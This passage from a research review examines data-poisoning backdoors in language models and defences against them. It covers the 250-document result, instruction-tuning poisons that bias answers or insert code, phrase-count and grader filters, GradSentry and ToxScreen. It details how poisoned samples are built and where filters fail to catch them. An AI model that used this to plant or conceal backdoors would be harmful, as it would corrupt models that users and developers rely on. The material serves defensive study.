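These figures come from ordinary requests, and Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. A review containing a trigger would need its own vote count. In the film-review example, pre-trained classifiers might well agree almost unanimously on a scathing review, but 101 of them would have no votes to spare against 50 poisoned samples.

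The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned sample controls a model's vote, but real attacks are often weaker. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* found that a variant of partition voting worked best among the defences it compared. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences between answers, far more than the guarantee covers for a vote of 20 models. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote.

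Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor from a finished model even when the backdoor is impossible to detect. Their method for removing every backdoor at once assumes that the correct labels closely follow a particular kind of mathematical function, which may not be true of labels that mark film reviews as positive or negative.

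## Filtering text for generative models, 2023 to 2026

A generative language model learns to predict the next token of a text, so its training samples need no class labels. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the samples are documents, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, a later stage, each sample pairs an instruction with a response for the model to imitate. Since there is no class label to target, the attacker tries to produce a kind of output, such as an insult, a biased answer or a reply to a request that the model should refuse.

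The model can learn a shortcut to such an output just as a classifier learns one to a label. Suppose 50 of 10,000 instructions contain "silver heron ledger" and their responses all recommend the same shop. Training raises the probability of each next token in a response. Nothing else in the 50 instructions predicts the shop's name, so the model learns to produce it from the phrase.

### Adapting the three checks

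A label audit of instruction data checks whether each response suits its instruction. This is harder to judge than whether a review is positive, because many responses can suit the same instruction, and a slightly flattering answer about a company is hard to call wrong. A web document has no instruction, so an auditor can only judge whether its parts belong together.

Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* that filtering out words that correlate strongly with a label works only for classification, because it requires labels. A defender can partly get around this by using a program to sort responses into kinds, such as refusals, hostile answers or answers that contain a web address, and then computing the z-score with the kind of response in place of the label. But the defender has to guess which kinds an attacker might want. In the shop example, sorting by hostility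 would reveal nothing. Counting phrases in the responses would work better, since the shop's name appears 50 times and always after the same phrase.

RONI would have to compare benchmark scores, and benchmarks are no more likely to contain the trigger than a validation set of reviews. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, tested seven kinds of poison in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction-response pairs. For each kind, they replaced 1% of the pairs and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the modified set. GPT-4 rated the clean model's responses to general instructions at 5.1 out of 10 and those of the poisoned models at 5.0 to 5.2. One kind of poison taught the model to insert a useless line of code into Python programs. That model solved 12.8% of a set of programming problems, while the clean model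 solved 9.8%, so a defender using RONI would have counted the poison as an improvement. Training a language model twice for every sample would also take far too much computation.

### The same 250 documents in a larger corpus

The poisoning rate has been the usual measure of an attack's size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), from a team at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, gives evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The larger models in this half therefore had much more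 clean data.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger, the word "sudo" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and regarded an increase of more than 50 as a clear breakdown.

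With 250 poisoned documents, the results at the end of training were as follows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Approximate increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not weaken. With 100 poisoned documents, it failed at every size. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time.

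They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. The zero-count argument for linear classifiers is another possible explanation, since training on clean text without the trigger phrase never changes the phrase's weight. Manoj and Blum's bound leads to the same expectation.

Clean data that do contain the trigger can greatly weaken the backdoor. In one test by Yan and colleagues, the trigger was any question about Joe Biden, and the poisoned responses were subtly negative about him. With about 260 poisoned samples, 44.5% of the model's answers about him were negative. Adding about 520 honest samples on the same subject reduced this to 13%. A defender who does not know the trigger can't choose the right samples to add, and a training set is unlikely to contain 520 honest texts with the phrase "silver heron ledger" by chance.

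Two further experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned samples is important. Souly and colleagues continued the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest, and the amount of clean data again made little difference.

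Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws. The gibberish test also measured models straight after pre-training, so it does not show whether the backdoor would survive later training. Training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that differed between runs.

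The poison in the main experiment would also be easy to remove. Hundreds of consecutive random tokens have very high perplexity, and even the 2019 language model that Wallace and colleagues used should be good enough to detect them. The experiment shows how few poisoned documents a model has to train on to learn the backdoor, but an attacker may have to submit many more to get 250 past a filter. Perplexity would be much less useful against the language-switching poison if both halves of each document are fluent.

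### Reading documents at random

A fixed number of poisoned documents makes random human audits hopeless for a large corpus. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned. The number of documents n that an auditor must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is given by

(1 − 250/100,000,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 1.2 million

Reading 1.2 million documents at one minute each takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. To have a 95% chance of seeing two poisoned documents and being able to compare them, the auditor must read about 1.9 million.

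If the attacker had to poison 0.5% of any corpus, an auditor who read 600 random documents would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, whether the corpus held ten thousand documents or ten billion. If the number of poisoned documents is instead fixed at 250, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the corpus for the same chance, so the work grows in proportion to the corpus's size.

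A program can read the entire corpus, and whether it detects the poison matters more than how precise it is. If it flags 2% of the honest documents, about 2 million, at most one flagged document in 8,000 is poisoned. No person could check them all, but a developer could discard them and keep 98% of the corpus.

### Counting phrases as the corpus grows

Phrase counting covers every document, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it also becomes less effective as the corpus grows. Suppose a defender suspects a backdoor that produces gibberish, and therefore marks every document that contains a long garbled passage. Suppose also that 1% of clean documents contain one, perhaps because of bad scans, and that the trigger phrase occurs in one clean document in 100,000 and in all 250 poisoned ones.

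The table compares it with a benign phrase, such as part of a common error message. The benign phrase occurs in one document in 10,000, and 5% of those documents are garbled.

| Documents | Honest documents with the trigger phrase | Garbled share of all documents with it | Its z-score | Z-score of the honest phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 96% | 154 | 4 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 21% | 70 | 40 |
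| 1 billion | 10,000 | 3.4% | 25 | 127 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 1.2% | 8 | 402 |

A phrase that is rare in 10,000 film reviews may not be rare on the web. The trigger phrase is easy to spot in the smallest corpus, but in the largest, its legitimate uses outnumber the poisoned ones by 400 to one, and the error message has a score 50 times as high.

These benign uses should weaken the backdoor, as the added samples about Joe Biden did, so an attacker has reason to choose a phrase that never occurs in benign text. Its z-score would be about 157 in a corpus of any size, but the defender would have more phrases to check in a larger one. By Zipf's law, a rough rule that a phrase's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the number of phrases that occur at least 250 times grows in proportion to the corpus. If 100 million documents contain a million such phrases, a billion documents contain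 about ten million. Many of these will be cookie notices, forum signatures and spam, which repeat the same words and tend to appear next to one kind of text.

Deleting duplicate documents would shorten the list, but it would not have removed the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, because each had a different opening and different random tokens.

### Grading the responses

For instruction tuning, a defender can ask a language model to grade each response and discard the pairs with low grades. Yan and colleagues tried this on their seven kinds of poison. They used a March 2023 version of ChatGPT as the grader, with a prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that selected good training samples from the same dataset.

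Each test began with 520 poisoned pairs. The table shows how many the filter let through, along with the share of responses that had the attacker's intended bias or inserted code before filtering:

| Effect of the poison | Clean model | Poisoned model | Poisoned pairs left | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Inserted line of code | 0.0% | 39.6% | 6 | 1.2% |
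| Positive about OpenAI | 82.0% | 97.0% | 12 | 2.3% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 14 | 2.7% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 64 | 12.3% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 73.0% | 83 | 16.0% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93.0% | 106 | 20.4% |

Retraining on the filtered data left the first four attacks with no more effect than chance variation in a clean model. The other three became weaker but did not disappear.

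The filter kept only about 9,200 of the 52,002 pairs, so its false rejection rate was 82%. It kept about 20% of the pairs that praised Joe Biden and 18% of the honest pairs, so discarding pairs at random would have worked slightly better against that attack. Pairs that were positive about abortion passed almost as often as honest ones.

The grader was used to find bad answers, and a favourable answer often looks like a good one. GPT-4's average rating of answers about Joe Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 with the negative poison, but only to 6.6 with the positive poison. Yan and colleagues read some of the biased responses and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

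Language models have improved greatly since 2023, and a current one would probably grade more accurately. The question put to the grader also matters. It could be whether the response takes a side that the instruction did not ask for, instead of how good the response is overall. This is closer to a label audit, but a single mildly biased response may still be within the range of honest opinion.

The bias is easier to see across many responses. Alpaca had only seven instructions that mentioned Joe Biden, and the attack added 520, a 75-fold increase. Suppose 5% of all responses in the dataset are negative, as are 44% of the poisoned ones, which matches how often the model that wrote them gave negative answers in a separate test. The name then has a z-score of about 40 for negative responses. A person would still have to investigate, since some subjects attract criticism without any poisoning.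 For example, 35.5% of the clean model's answers about Donald Trump were negative.

Losing 82% of the honest pairs may be acceptable in instruction tuning, where a small set of good samples can be enough. Yan and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite every response, the equivalent of relabelling all the film reviews, but decided against it because it might greatly change the quality of the data.

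### The shape of a single gradient

An influence estimate compares a training sample's gradient with that of a failed output, so it needs an example of the failure. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that analyzes each sample's gradient on its own. It runs before fine-tuning and requires neither a trigger nor a failed output.

GradSentry uses the gradient for the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into a probability for every possible next token. This gradient is a matrix:

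G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ) · hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the positions t in the text. The vector hₜ is the model's representation of the text up to position t, pₜ lists the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, and eₜ has a 1 for the token that actually comes next and zeros elsewhere. pₜ − eₜ is the model's prediction error, the same quantity as p − y in logistic regression.

The filter then does the following for each sample:

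1. Keep an eighth of the matrix's rows and an eighth of its columns to save time.
2. Calculate the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions.
3. Divide each by their total, giving shares q₁ to q₁₆.
4. Calculate the spectral entropy, H = −Σ q·log q / log 16.

H is 0 if a single direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. If one direction accounts for 85% and the other fifteen for 1% each, H is about 0.3. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned samples usually have higher entropy than clean ones. They explain that the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and output from a poisoned sample, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

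To set the threshold, GradSentry looks for a gap between a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group, and discards everything above the gap. If there is no clear gap, the threshold is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the input, and biblical style. They poisoned 10% of each dataset. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 50–99.5% of triggered questions, and after filtering they never succeeded. The false rejection rates with poison in the table follow from the reported F1 scores:

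| Dataset | Samples | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate with poison | False rejection rate without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 3,401 | 0% | 8.0–9.6% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 5,000 | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 5,000 | 0% | under 0.1% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 5,000 | 0% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.6% |

The filter also found all the poisoned samples at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Two other filters, which group similar samples, discarded far more clean data when there was no attack. CUBE discarded 9–43% of each clean dataset, and GraCeFul, which groups samples by their gradients, discarded 4–48%. Entropy also separated clean from poisoned samples in six other models with about 6 to 9 billion parameters.

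These results are impressive, but in every attack tested, the trigger made the model add the same invitation to click on a malicious link. In FreebaseQA, this put the same words at the end of 500 of 5,000 responses, so counting phrases in the responses would have revealed them immediately.

The formula also suggests that the filter may partly detect response length. Each position adds one direction to the gradient, so the number of nonzero singular values can't exceed the number of positions. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in fine-tuning, a three-token answer has an entropy of at most 0.4, and an answer of six tokens or fewer can't reach 0.7. Answers to trivia questions are often that short, while an answer with an added sentence and web address is much longer. The filter would face a harder test if the clean responses were longer.

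In the film-review task, the response might be the single token "positive". The gradient would then have only one nonzero singular value. The entropy would be zero for every sample, poisoned or not, so fifty reviews containing "silver heron ledger" would all pass.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack meant to evade the filter by surrounding the poison with more ordinary text. GradSentry still found every poisoned sample, but the link remained in the responses. The team did not test an attack that directly minimises the entropy, and they limit their robustness claim accordingly.

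The filter takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so 10,050 samples would take at most nine minutes. At the same speed, 100 million documents would take one processor 23 to 58 days, which is practical for a company that can divide the work among hundreds of processors. However, web documents would probably take longer per sample because they are usually longer than trivia questions. Zhao and colleagues say the method needs further study before anyone applies it to pre-training.

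### When the poison gets through

If the filter misses enough poisoned samples to plant a backdoor, the defender has to find it in the trained model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on about 800 backdoored models. The team built them from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, classify harmful messages as safe, write in a negative tone, or criticise one particular person.

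The defender in these tests can inspect the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. The simplest method was the most successful. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger step by step never found it.

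The ranking could succeed only because the real trigger was among the candidates. A defender might find a one-token trigger such as "cf" by testing every token, which would require several million responses. But 24,000 tokens form about 14 trillion three-token sequences, so nobody could find "silver heron ledger" this way unless part of the phrase also activates the backdoor. A list of tokens also can't include a trigger that is a subject or a style of writing.

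False alarms are another problem, because many strings can make a model misbehave without any backdoor. In one version of Llama 3.1, half of the random tokens made the model answer at least 53% of the harmful requests. In a small Qwen model, 97% of random tokens changed the label of a harmful message to safe, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false alarms by measuring how strongly the input interacts with the model's weights. A real trigger usually reduced this interaction, while other strings that caused the same behaviour did not.

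One benchmark might have revealed the poisoning: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its scores differed from a clean model's by up to 10 percentage points, while the average score on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell when the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests and rose when it made the tone negative, so a defender using RONI would have accepted the poison that raised the score. The comparison also requires a clean model trained on otherwise identical data, which the defender in ToxScreen does not have.

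Repairing the model may be easier than finding the trigger. Kim and Lee add harmless triggers to the training data, each paired with a nonsense response. They then use 128 clean samples to train the model to ignore these triggers, and expect it to stop responding to the attacker's trigger too. In a test with 20% poison, four different triggers made Llama 2 respond abusively in 84–96% of cases. After the repair, none did so in more than 1% of cases. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 samples, three of the four triggers still worked in more than 80% of cases.

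The repair made a newer model, Qwen3, worse at following general instructions. A clean version followed 90% correctly and the repaired versions 77–81%, though the poison itself accounted for most of that loss. The method has to be applied during training, so it would not help somebody who receives a finished model.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the model. A developer that keeps its data can search it again when a better filter becomes available or the model produces a suspicious output. The auditor in ToxScreen has lost that advantage. Anthropic also calls for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples, but its account of the experiment does not describe how the company screens its own training data.
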